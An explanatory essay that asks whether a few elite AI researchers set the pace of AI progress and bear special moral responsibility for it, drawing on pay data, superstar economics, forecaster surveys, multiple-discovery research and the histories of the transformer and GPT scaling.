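# Do individual AI researchers control the pace of AI, and are they responsible for what follows?

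## What does it mean to say that one researcher is pivotal?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Leading AI companies*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of organisations behind the most powerful systems at "a handful". These labs compete hard for researchers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's advances in mathematical and scientific reasoning, had lunch with a founder of Google and played poker at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was choosing an employer. Companies that recruit this way presumably believe that the arrival of better AI, or at least their own share in it, depends on a few individuals. If it does, those individuals may also be more responsible than most people for what the technology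 does.

### Where researchers enter

Progress in AI has three main inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that labs use to train models and run experiments. Data is the text, code, images and other material that models learn from. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that a model reaches the same ability with less compute. If a new training method matches last year's model with half the compute, a lab can keep the saving or, more often, use as much compute as before to get a better model.

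Researchers affect AI progress mainly through algorithms and decisions about how to use compute. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that frontier labs have too little compute to test every idea, so somebody has to choose which ideas and experiments are worth it. Skill at making these choices is called research taste. In the essay's hypothetical example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A top researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" one gets insights from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with the same two insights.

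Much of this skill is knowledge of what has already failed. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a recipe, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the bidding for AI staff in China. The recipe covers how large to make the model, in what proportions to mix the data, which training route to take, and which tricks matter. One full experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan in compute, sometimes over a hundred million, so a wrong choice can cost far more than several researchers' annual pay. But executives set the compute budget, and they can cut it.

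### The argument for unusual responsibility

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and to shorten them is to bring that date nearer. The argument that a few researchers bear responsibility for the date has four premises:

1. A few people produce much of the progress in AI.
2. Those people are hard to replace.
3. The date at which advanced AI arrives matters morally.
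4. Those who knowingly change that date bear responsibility for the change.

The conclusion is that a few researchers bear an unusual responsibility for how advanced AI turns out.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because someone can do a great deal of important work that a colleague would have finished a month later. The argument depends on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or act. To estimate a researcher's counterfactual impact, one has to imagine the field without that person, including how everyone else would respond. The lab might promote a deputy, a teammate might pick up the project, or a rival might find the same method. Strictly speaking, a researcher is pivotal only if the outcome still differs after all those responses. A researcher is replaceable if others would make the same contribution nearly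 as well and nearly as soon.

Premise 3 does not specify whether it is good or bad for advanced AI to arrive sooner. Someone who expects it to cure diseases will think each month of delay costs lives, and will credit whoever brings the date forward. Someone who thinks the world is unprepared will think an earlier date takes away time people needed for precautions. Both can accept all four premises and disagree only on whether the responsible researcher deserves praise or blame.

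AI companies themselves have written that the stakes might be very high. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Companies list risks in it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is more relevant to the word "knowingly" in premise 4, because an Anthropic researcher can hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility.

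### Four claims under one word

People who call a researcher pivotal may mean any of these:

- The researcher is valuable to an employer, which would earn less or be worth less without them.
- The researcher decides which lab leads.
- The researcher changes the pace of the whole field.
- The researcher changes what kind of AI gets built: its purposes, its safeguards, how thoroughly anyone tests it.

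The responsibility argument is about the pace of the field. Most of the evidence people offer for it, such as pay, poaching and falls in share prices, is about a researcher's value to an employer or the contest between labs. A researcher can be valuable to an employer, or help one lab get ahead of another, without changing the field's pace at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab A will reach some milestone in 24 months and lab B in 25, and that one researcher at A saves whichever lab employs her a month. If she moves to B, A will need 25 months and B will need 24. Both labs have good reason to bid for her, and her move puts B ahead, but the world still gets the milestone in 24 months. If she left AI altogether, both labs would need 25 months, and the milestone would come a month later. Her exit can't delay the milestone past the date when B would reach it without her, so if B were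 only a week behind A, the delay would be a week, however much her exit slowed A.

A real case has the same outline. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer and a team of researchers back from a start-up, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Within days of Shazeer's departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% on the following Monday. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, attributed the drop to the two departures, so investors apparently thought the pair valuable.

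It is harder to tell whether they decided Google's place in the race. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Google's next flagship model was months behind its June target. But Kahn had already described Google's models as trailing those of Anthropic and OpenAI when the news of the exits broke, and current and former employees blamed a slow, risk-averse bureaucracy, so the departures may have contributed little to the delay. As for the pace of the field, both researchers kept working on AI, at two of Google's rivals. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier labs as a tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool, which means that many celebrated departures are transfers between labs.

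The invented example treats the researcher as a fixed quantity of ability, but she also brings know-how with her. An Epoch AI essay on how labs keep up with one another lists several ways know-how spreads: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. Once one lab has succeeded, others know that the thing can be done and put more effort into it. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba (the initial training of models that handle images and video as well as text) before joining ByteDance in 2024. It credits the move with a rapid advance that underlies ByteDance's Seedance models. It compares such people to star chefs: when one changes restaurants, the recipe spreads, no restaurant stays ahead for long, and the cooking improves everywhere. On that account, a move between labs speeds up the whole field a little.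 But Axios also reports that departures interrupt projects and unsettle teams at the lab left behind. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case, and we can't infer either from a large bid for a researcher.

Influence over what kind of AI gets built is separate from influence over its pace. Kahn took Jumper's hiring as part of Anthropic's plan to do more in biology, and such a change could matter a good deal without moving any date. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that technical staff shape AI through many small decisions about what to build and how to test it, and by pressing executives over military contracts and oversight. It also concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model they thought too risky. By October 2026, Curi (2026) was reporting in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers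 were leading a revolt at their companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. But a revolt is a group effort, so it is poor evidence of what any one researcher could do alone.

### How many people matter?

Public estimates of the size of the group run from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, and Sam Altman has supported both ends. In an August 2025 CNBC interview, reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025), he described the bidding for researchers as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the few algorithmic ideas still needed for superintelligence. He also guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people in the world were capable of the work, and said that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names".

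These two statements are compatible, because one describes what the companies bidding for researchers hope to get and the other is Altman's own view of the supply. But Altman had an obvious reason to say that talent is plentiful, since Meta was then trying to hire OpenAI's staff with offers that he had put at $100 million and more. In late 2023, before that bidding began, he had publicly marvelled at "10,000x" researchers, a play on the old industry saying that the best programmers are ten times as good as the average.

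Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that about 150 AI researchers with enough funding could create an OpenAI. Much of that funding would go on chips, which Nvidia sells. Huang was describing the size of a sufficient team, which doesn't show how many such teams the world could supply.

The Brookings essay has an even smaller figure, "maybe 100 people" who know how to make a state-of-the-art model. It comes from an unnamed technologist, and the essay grants that the number has since grown. Its author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. Investors in young AI companies are often paying for a team more than for a product, so they do well when others believe that such teams are rare. (The author's own purpose in the essay is to persuade staff to use their power, which also goes better if they have a lot of it.)

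Recruiters and their clients tend to give low figures too. Eight sources told Reuters that the elite group numbers from a few dozen to around a thousand. A headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 said 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, but headhunters have a financial interest in scarcity. Journalists have also published figures without saying where they come from, which makes them weak evidence. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) refers to "perhaps only a few hundred people" able to build frontier systems at scale, and *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) gives about 2,000 who can push the boundaries of the research.

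A Hoover Institution analysis found 356 authors on the seven foundational papers from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Author lists include people who did very little, and the count covers several years, so it cannot show how many authors were hard to replace. Still, it casts some doubt on the claim that 100 people in the world know how to build a model like DeepSeek's.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different people. The low figures are mostly for people who have already run a very large training effort, and hardly anyone can get that experience outside the few companies that own enough chips. The high figure is for people who could learn to do this work. Lazarus reports that OpenAI takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience into a six-month residency, and that nearly all who perform well receive a permanent offer. This suggests the group can grow,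 though six months is not enough to prepare a physicist to lead a billion-dollar training run. A researcher may therefore be very hard to replace this quarter but fairly easy to replace in three years, so premise 2 means little unless it specifies a period.

### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "pivotal", is ambiguous. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their act helped to bring it about. This can mean that their work went into the outcome or, more strongly, that the outcome would have been different without it. A researcher who wrote part of a model's training code is responsible for the model in the weaker sense, even if a colleague would otherwise have written the same code that week.

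A person deserves blame for a past outcome only if they did something wrong, knew or was in a position to know what was at stake, and had a reasonable alternative. Someone who published a useful training method long before anyone could foresee its uses may be one cause of a later disaster without deserving blame for it. Praise for a good outcome raises much the same questions about knowledge and choice.

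Duties for the future concern what a person should do now, and even people who have done nothing wrong can have them. The inventor of that training method may understand its dangers better than anyone else, and so have a duty to warn people about them. How to divide responsibility among thousands of contributors is a separate problem with its own theories.

The meaning of premise 4 depends on the kind of responsibility it refers to. If it refers to causal responsibility, it is nearly true by definition, because anyone who changes a date is one of the causes of the change. If it refers to blame, it needs an account of what the researcher knew and whether hastening or delaying AI was wrong. If it refers to duties for the future, the date may not matter, since a researcher who cannot change the arrival of advanced AI by even a day may still be the one who can insist on another round of tests.

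## Are top AI researchers as exceptional as their pay suggests?

People who believe a few researchers produce much of the progress in AI often point to what labs pay them. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a chart of yearly pay, ranging from about $50,000 for a postdoc (a temporary university researcher with a doctorate) to over $30 million for a star at a frontier lab. Most of the star's colleagues earn about $1 million. If pay were proportional to ability, one star would be as good as 30 ordinary researchers at the same lab, or 600 postdocs.

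The figure of 600 can't be right as a measure of research ability, because a postdoc who joins a frontier lab may immediately earn twenty times as much without becoming a better researcher. Pay gaps between researchers at the same lab are harder to dismiss as evidence of differences in ability.

### The offers of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI took its figure for stars from news reports. Many such reports date from the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new superintelligence team. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put Meta's best offers at more than $100 million for the first year and cited a WIRED report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple, would get $200 million over several years. The median research scientist at Meta made about $400,000 a year. For comparison, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)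 reported that the median pay of chief executives at large listed American companies was $17.1 million in 2024.

Meta disputed some of this. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and a spokesman complained that the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. But Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value the company creates, according to the Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

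More ordinary offers were still very large. Two sources told Newcomer about Meta offers from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, mostly in stock. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported pay of $3 million to $7 million a year for senior AI research scientists and more than $10 million for some top engineers. So packages of $100 million or more are probably rare even among well-known researchers, but a tenfold pay gap between colleagues is believable.

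Top pay is lower in China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that packages for elite specialists reach 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million. 华尔街见闻 found that a few people on each company's model team have packages above 100 million yuan, but that threshold is about $14 million, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for a star. Either the American stars are much better than the Chinese ones, or American companies have more money and more at stake.

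### How small differences in ability become large differences in pay

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect, in which a large market turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay. It needs two conditions:

1. One person's work can reach a large market.
2. Buyers can't easily make up for lower quality with greater quantity.

A plumber fixes one sink at a time, so a slightly better plumber can charge only slightly more, whereas a singer's recording can reach every listener at once. In an essay, Epoch AI used American labour statistics to compare 90th-percentile pay with median pay in several occupations. The ratio was 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers. Few people would say that Taylor Swift sings several times as well as other extremely popular singers, but Epoch estimated that she earned about $65 million from Spotify in 2025, while several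 of them earned $5 million to $25 million.

To see how this could work in AI, suppose, with invented numbers, that a very good researcher makes a product worth an extra $1.00 a year to each user, and a star makes it worth an extra $1.02. The star is then worth $20 a year more to a lab with a thousand users, but $20 million a year more to a lab with a billion. If very good researchers are common enough that labs can hire them for $1 million, rival labs with a billion users might bid the star's pay up to $21 million, which is 21 times as much for work that is 2% better.

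That is possible only because of the second condition. If two very good researchers could together produce the extra two cents, the lab would hire a second one for $1 million, and no lab would pay the star much more than the two would cost together.

Frontier labs seem to meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and the same few models serve all of them. Because compute is scarce, hiring more researchers doesn't produce proportionally more results. In Epoch AI's example, a star gets three insights from ten experiments, while a very good researcher gets two. That makes the star 1.5 times as productive, and hiring more very good researchers doesn't close the gap. If the third insight is worth $30 million, the lab has reason to pay the star almost $30 million more than a very good researcher, although their results differ by only one experiment in ten.

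The lab might be able to get the third insight by paying for more compute instead. If a very good researcher keeps learning from one experiment in five, she needs 15 experiments to learn what the star learns from ten. 华尔街见闻 reports that one full experiment costs tens of millions of yuan, so the five extra experiments would cost 100 million yuan or more, about what the best-paid researchers in China reportedly earn in a year.

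But the example depends on all the very good researchers missing the same things. If the second one noticed two different results, the pair would have four insights, and the lab could do without the star. Epoch AI grants that real researchers do vary like this and can coordinate what they work on. It also mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats research as apple-picking. Researchers of the same quality keep reaching for the same apples, so each one added contributes much less than the one before. A lab that already has several stars therefore gains less from one more, and presumably loses less when one leaves.

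Top AI researchers would earn far more than their colleagues whether they were slightly better or vastly better, so we can't tell from the pay gaps which is true. Their output may still differ greatly, because research takes several skills, such as inventing algorithms, engineering, and coordinating many chips. If these skills multiply one another, someone who is 30% better at each of five skills will be about 3.7 times as productive.

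### Racing, secrets and management

Labs also pay for things other than research skill, and most of these affect a lab's competitive position more than they affect the pace of the field.

The most obvious is the race itself. Epoch AI suggests that labs may be competing to automate large parts of human labour, a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a great deal. It compares them to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly sooner, with almost no benefit to society. 宁 similarly describes buyers basing their bids on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Such a bid can be enormous even if hiring the researcher only changes which lab comes first, as in the earlier example, where the researcher's move didn't change the date of the milestone.

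A company can also spend a lot on recruiting researchers and end the year with slightly fewer than it began with. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a People in AI count cited by 宁. Most of those people were surely not stars, and the count doesn't show how good the arrivals were compared with those who left.

Researchers also know trade secrets, especially the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. A lab that hires such a researcher avoids paying to run those experiments itself. The researcher's pay then partly reflects how much their former employer spent on compute, and a less talented colleague who sat in the same meetings might be worth nearly as much. The hire helps the lab catch up, which can speed up the field somewhat, but the discovery had already been made. According to 华尔街见闻, some candidates begin describing their team's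 methods during the job interview, so a lab may learn some of these methods without hiring anyone.

Many highly paid researchers are also managers. Noam Brown, whom Epoch AI uses as an example of a star, has called himself a manager at OpenAI. A manager's pay depends on what the whole team produces, so a manager may be worth tens of millions to the company and still be replaceable by a deputy who could run the team nearly as well.

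Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, argue that the idea of the lone genius doesn't match how science works. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations consistently had more impact, and another in which the most cited scientists' most influential papers tended to have many authors. They conclude that strong institutions are a better investment than any single person. But important projects attract more people and money, which could explain much of the link between team size and impact. A team of hundreds may also still depend heavily on whoever chose the project.

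Some of the money only replaces what a researcher gives up by moving. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for shares that recruits would forfeit at their old employers, so that part of a package depends on the old employer's share price. The bidding also raised pay for people who never moved. Entrepreneur reports that after eight OpenAI researchers had joined Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer promised that the company was "recalibrating" compensation.

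Pay has also changed much faster than ability could have. An algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that an ordinary researcher's minimum acceptable pay had risen from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million in a year. Doctoral interns in the most sought-after areas can earn in two days what such interns averaged in a month two years before. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, recalled in 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026) that doctoral graduates with no experience could get 3 to 4 million yuan a year in 2023 and 2024. By 2026, Wei said, some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading labs could hardly get an interview, because only a few companies were still competing to build large models.

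These two accounts don't fit together perfectly, but in both, pay depends on how many buyers there are and how much they can spend. 宁 calls this a bottleneck premium. It goes to whoever works at the narrowest point in the process at the time, and if the bottleneck moves, that person's skills are worth less.

High pay is some evidence of ability, since labs watch their researchers work and have good reason to avoid wasting money. But a researcher can be worth that pay while making only a small difference to the lab's results. Wei thinks 100 million yuan a year is not expensive for a top researcher, because training costs run to tens of billions. If a company spends 20 billion yuan, a researcher on 100 million pays for herself by making that spending half a percent more effective. At the large American companies, the improvement needed could be even smaller. Schneier and Sanders put the combined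 2025 spending on AI by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion, an average of $95 billion each. A package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of that average. Labs may also be wrong about how much a researcher's quality matters, as Epoch AI notes.

### Estimates from researchers themselves

A few forecasters have tried to estimate differences in ability by asking people from the labs. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI comes to automate its own research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. Eight people answered, and the median answer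 was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had themselves guessed 4 times.

A real lab already employs its best people, so raising everyone else to their level would speed it up by less than the 6.25-fold gap between the all-median company and the all-best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a lab's present staff is at the geometric midpoint of that gap. The present staff is then 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company, and the all-best company is 2.5 times as fast again. They gave the 2.5 a 90% range of 1.25 to 5. They based the midpoint on their own judgment rather than the survey.

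For research taste, excluding engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25. This is the source of AI 2027's claim that a company's best researchers have about three times the taste of its median researcher.

This is very weak evidence. Eight friends of the forecasters guessed at the speed of hypothetical companies, and they may already have shared the forecasters' outlook. The estimate also isn't fully independent of pay. Kokotajlo and Lifland list differences in salary among their reasons for thinking researchers vary widely in taste, and the superstar effect makes that a poor reason. The respondents probably also knew roughly what the stars at their companies earned.

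At the end of 2025 the forecasters published a revised model, the AI Futures Model. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. In the model, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations up, which makes that factor about 1.5 (the 3.1th root of 3.7). A researcher at the 84th percentile, one standard deviation up, therefore gets about 1.5 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and one at the 98th percentile, about two standard deviations up, gets about 2.3 times as much.

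The forecasters checked the shape of this curve by asking 12 people how the top researcher compares with one at the 90th percentile and with the median. If a few geniuses stood far above everyone else, the factor should jump near the top, but in the answers it hardly changed. The factor between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the factor for the whole range from the median up, assuming a pool of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 times assuming a pool of 100. But these are 12 people's impressions, and the forecasters warn against relying on them.

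Nobody has a good way to measure taste directly. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR, consists of small, isolated problems, while work at a lab involves huge codebases, vague goals and constant coordination. Anthropic has tried to measure judgment about research ideas with a benchmark called TASTE. AI safety researchers scored model-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Holding these discussions and keeping only high-confidence judgments raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%, where chance would give 50%. On the 92 comparisons in the finished benchmark, Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers match the agreed answer 77% of the time.

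Low agreement is compatible with large differences in taste, because someone with much better taste than her colleagues would often disagree with them. But if researchers can barely agree on which of two proposals is better, they may not be reliable judges of who has the best taste, and both the surveys and the labs' bids depend on that judgment.

In the AI Futures Model, a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' tastes. With 1,000 researchers on the curve described above, the average is about 1.09 and would fall by about 0.25% if the best researcher left. One objection is that averaging understates the influence of the people who set a lab's direction, because their taste affects the experiments that hundreds of others run. The forecasters accepted that another way of combining tastes might be better, and said that a faithful version would have to track how much compute each person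 controls.

The difference could be large. Suppose, at the other extreme, that the person with the best taste chooses every experiment in a lab of 1,000. If she left, the lab's taste would fall by about 70% if an average researcher took over, but by only about 9% if the second-best did, whom the same curve puts at about 3.4. To judge whether she is replaceable, we would need to compare her with her likely successor, but the 6.25, 3.25 and 3.7 figures all compare the best researcher with the median one.

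## Would someone else soon have made the same discoveries?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same finding at about the same time. If it is common in AI, even brilliant researchers may be replaceable. The person who would take a researcher's place may work at another company and know nothing of her project.

### Multiple discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

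The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person appears to have made. Scientists who would have made a discovery a little later usually drop the problem when they read that someone else has solved it, so there is no record of how close they were. As Brooke recounts in the London Review of Books, Merton also pointed to scientists' concern for being first, since they would have little reason to hurry if nobody else could make the same discovery.

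Merton still thought geniuses were important. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he described the genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". Others would eventually make all of a genius's discoveries, but it would take many people. His example in 1961 was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Thirty other scientists, between them, also made at least 32 of Kelvin's discoveries.

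A researcher can speed up the field even if someone else would soon have made each of her discoveries. She might make six discoveries, each three months before anyone else would have. If they are separate improvements to the same model, losing her would delay the field by three months. If each depends on the one before it, the delays could add up to eighteen months.

Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. We know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so we can't say how many people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. If funders reduced the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, he wrote, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. This matters for AI because only a few companies can afford the largest experiments.

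The main objection to lists of multiples is that their compilers count loosely similar findings as the same. Critics harshly criticized the 1922 list for this, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The conservation of energy is a standard example of this problem. The historian Thomas Kuhn named 12 pioneers of the idea in 1959, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the number to 20. But it credits them with grasping "essential parts" of the concept, and Bowler and Morus (2020) note that the pioneers described their findings in various ways. If each pioneer found a different part, then without any one of them, the other 19 might not have found that part.

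Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that nearly all important inventions, including the pioneering ones, had several inventors at about the same time. He cites a history that names eight inventors of the steamboat. But some of his other examples depend on how broadly one describes the invention. Others had the general idea of a steam engine before James Watt, who contributed a particular version. Many people may be close to inventing some kind of steam engine when only one is close to a version that works well enough to matter.

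A list of multiples also leaves out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count both duplicated and unduplicated discoveries. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% of being beaten over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

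These rates are low. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance each year of discovering an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance each year, which would cut the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years to 12%.

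Even a 10% chance each year would mean an average wait of ten years, which is slow by the standards of AI. For a 50% chance of rediscovery within six months, the annual chance would have to be 75%. Odds that high are likely only when many well-equipped teams are racing to make the same discovery. Clancy concludes that someone else would often have made a discovery if people could see beforehand that it would be important, but that this is less likely if its importance became clear only afterwards. So for each major advance in AI, we need to know whether people recognized its importance beforehand.

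### A few discoveries behind most of the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains in language models to particular discoveries. An earlier estimate was that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The team replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

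The big exception was the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend, they estimated that the LSTM would need 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 times as much at those of 2023.

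DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper added another factor of 3.7 by showing that the accepted rule made models too large for the amount of text they learned from. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came to a factor of 2.6. Together these factors give a gain of roughly 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and Chinchilla for 16%.

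The exact percentages are not very reliable. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, so the figure of 352 extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers well and much less time on large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap between them. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't test improvements in training data, and its total differs from the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

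Still, if the result is roughly right, it supports the claim that a few people produce much of the progress in AI. The transformer paper has eight authors and the Chinchilla paper has 22, so 30 people wrote the papers behind 88% of the measured gain. But they may have been replaceable. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't explain how. If they worked it out themselves, two rival labs made the discovery without the 22 authors. If they heard it through gossip, the authors may have been more important than the date of the paper suggests.

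The gains also depended on compute that other people paid for. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress since 2012 might be only about twentyfold at small compute budgets. Models of AI progress usually multiply the quality of the algorithms by the amount of training compute, so improving either one helps immediately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this for language models and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, someone who finds a method two years before anyone can afford to use it has not brought advanced AI any closer, provided someone else would have found it within those two years.

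But a method that helps mainly at large scale is easy to overlook, because its benefit looks modest in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a lab may have to commit a lot of compute before it can recognise such a method. By Clancy's reasoning, fewer people would then look for it, and the one who pursued it anyway would be harder to replace.

### The transformer, 2017

"Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, came out of work at Google to improve machine translation, a problem that every large AI lab considered important. Its main ingredient was already public. In 2014, researchers in Montreal had introduced attention, a technique that lets a model look back at the most relevant words. By 2016, a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, had used attention without a recurrent network for a simpler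 task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Other labs were also trying to avoid processing text one word at a time, which wastes modern chips' ability to do many calculations at once. In October 2016, DeepMind published a translation model that avoided it. Facebook published another in May 2017, which used attention in each layer of the part that produces the translation and beat Google's LSTM system. The transformer paper came out the following month. Its largest model took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so dozens of labs could have run the same experiment.

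"Attention Is All You Need" credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first models, and Noam Shazeer, later a co-lead of Gemini, with several of the design's central details. Facebook's model shows that others were close to a fast translation system that used a lot of attention, but not that they were close to this particular combination. The steam engine presents the same difficulty. A rival system that kept Facebook's approach might have translated just as well in 2017 and then improved less as compute grew, and nobody would have noticed for years.

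Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If nobody had ever found the transformer or anything as good, growth at that rate would have taken about four years to make up for a factor of 352. This is a rough and uncertain upper limit on the delay, because LSTMs also make poor use of large numbers of chips and investors might have spent less on worse models. The real delay would probably have been much shorter. One or two years seems a reasonable guess, because the ingredients were public, the experiment was cheap and at least three teams were working on the same bottleneck.

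### The scaling of GPT, 2018 to 2020

The method behind OpenAI's first GPT model, published in June 2018, was close to a multiple discovery. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapted it to other tasks with a little extra training. Two other teams had published similar methods that January and February, and Google published its own transformer version, BERT, in October.

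OpenAI stood out for how far it took the approach. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. In between, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more compute, data and parameters. A team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had already reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as training data grows, but OpenAI was willing to risk a very large training run on the idea.

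People disagree about whether this handful of believers in scaling brought language models forward by years. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that OpenAI was acting on a belief that the much richer Google Brain and DeepMind did not share. Google had invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and could easily have paid for GPT-3, which by outside estimates used a few million dollars' worth of compute. Yet neither Google nor DeepMind published a dense model of that size (one that uses all its parameters for every word) until DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, about eighteen months after GPT-3. They might have taken much longer if GPT-3 had not shown them that scaling worked. Scaling also looks like one of Clancy's fragile ideas, since many experts doubted that bigger models would be so much more useful until they saw one.

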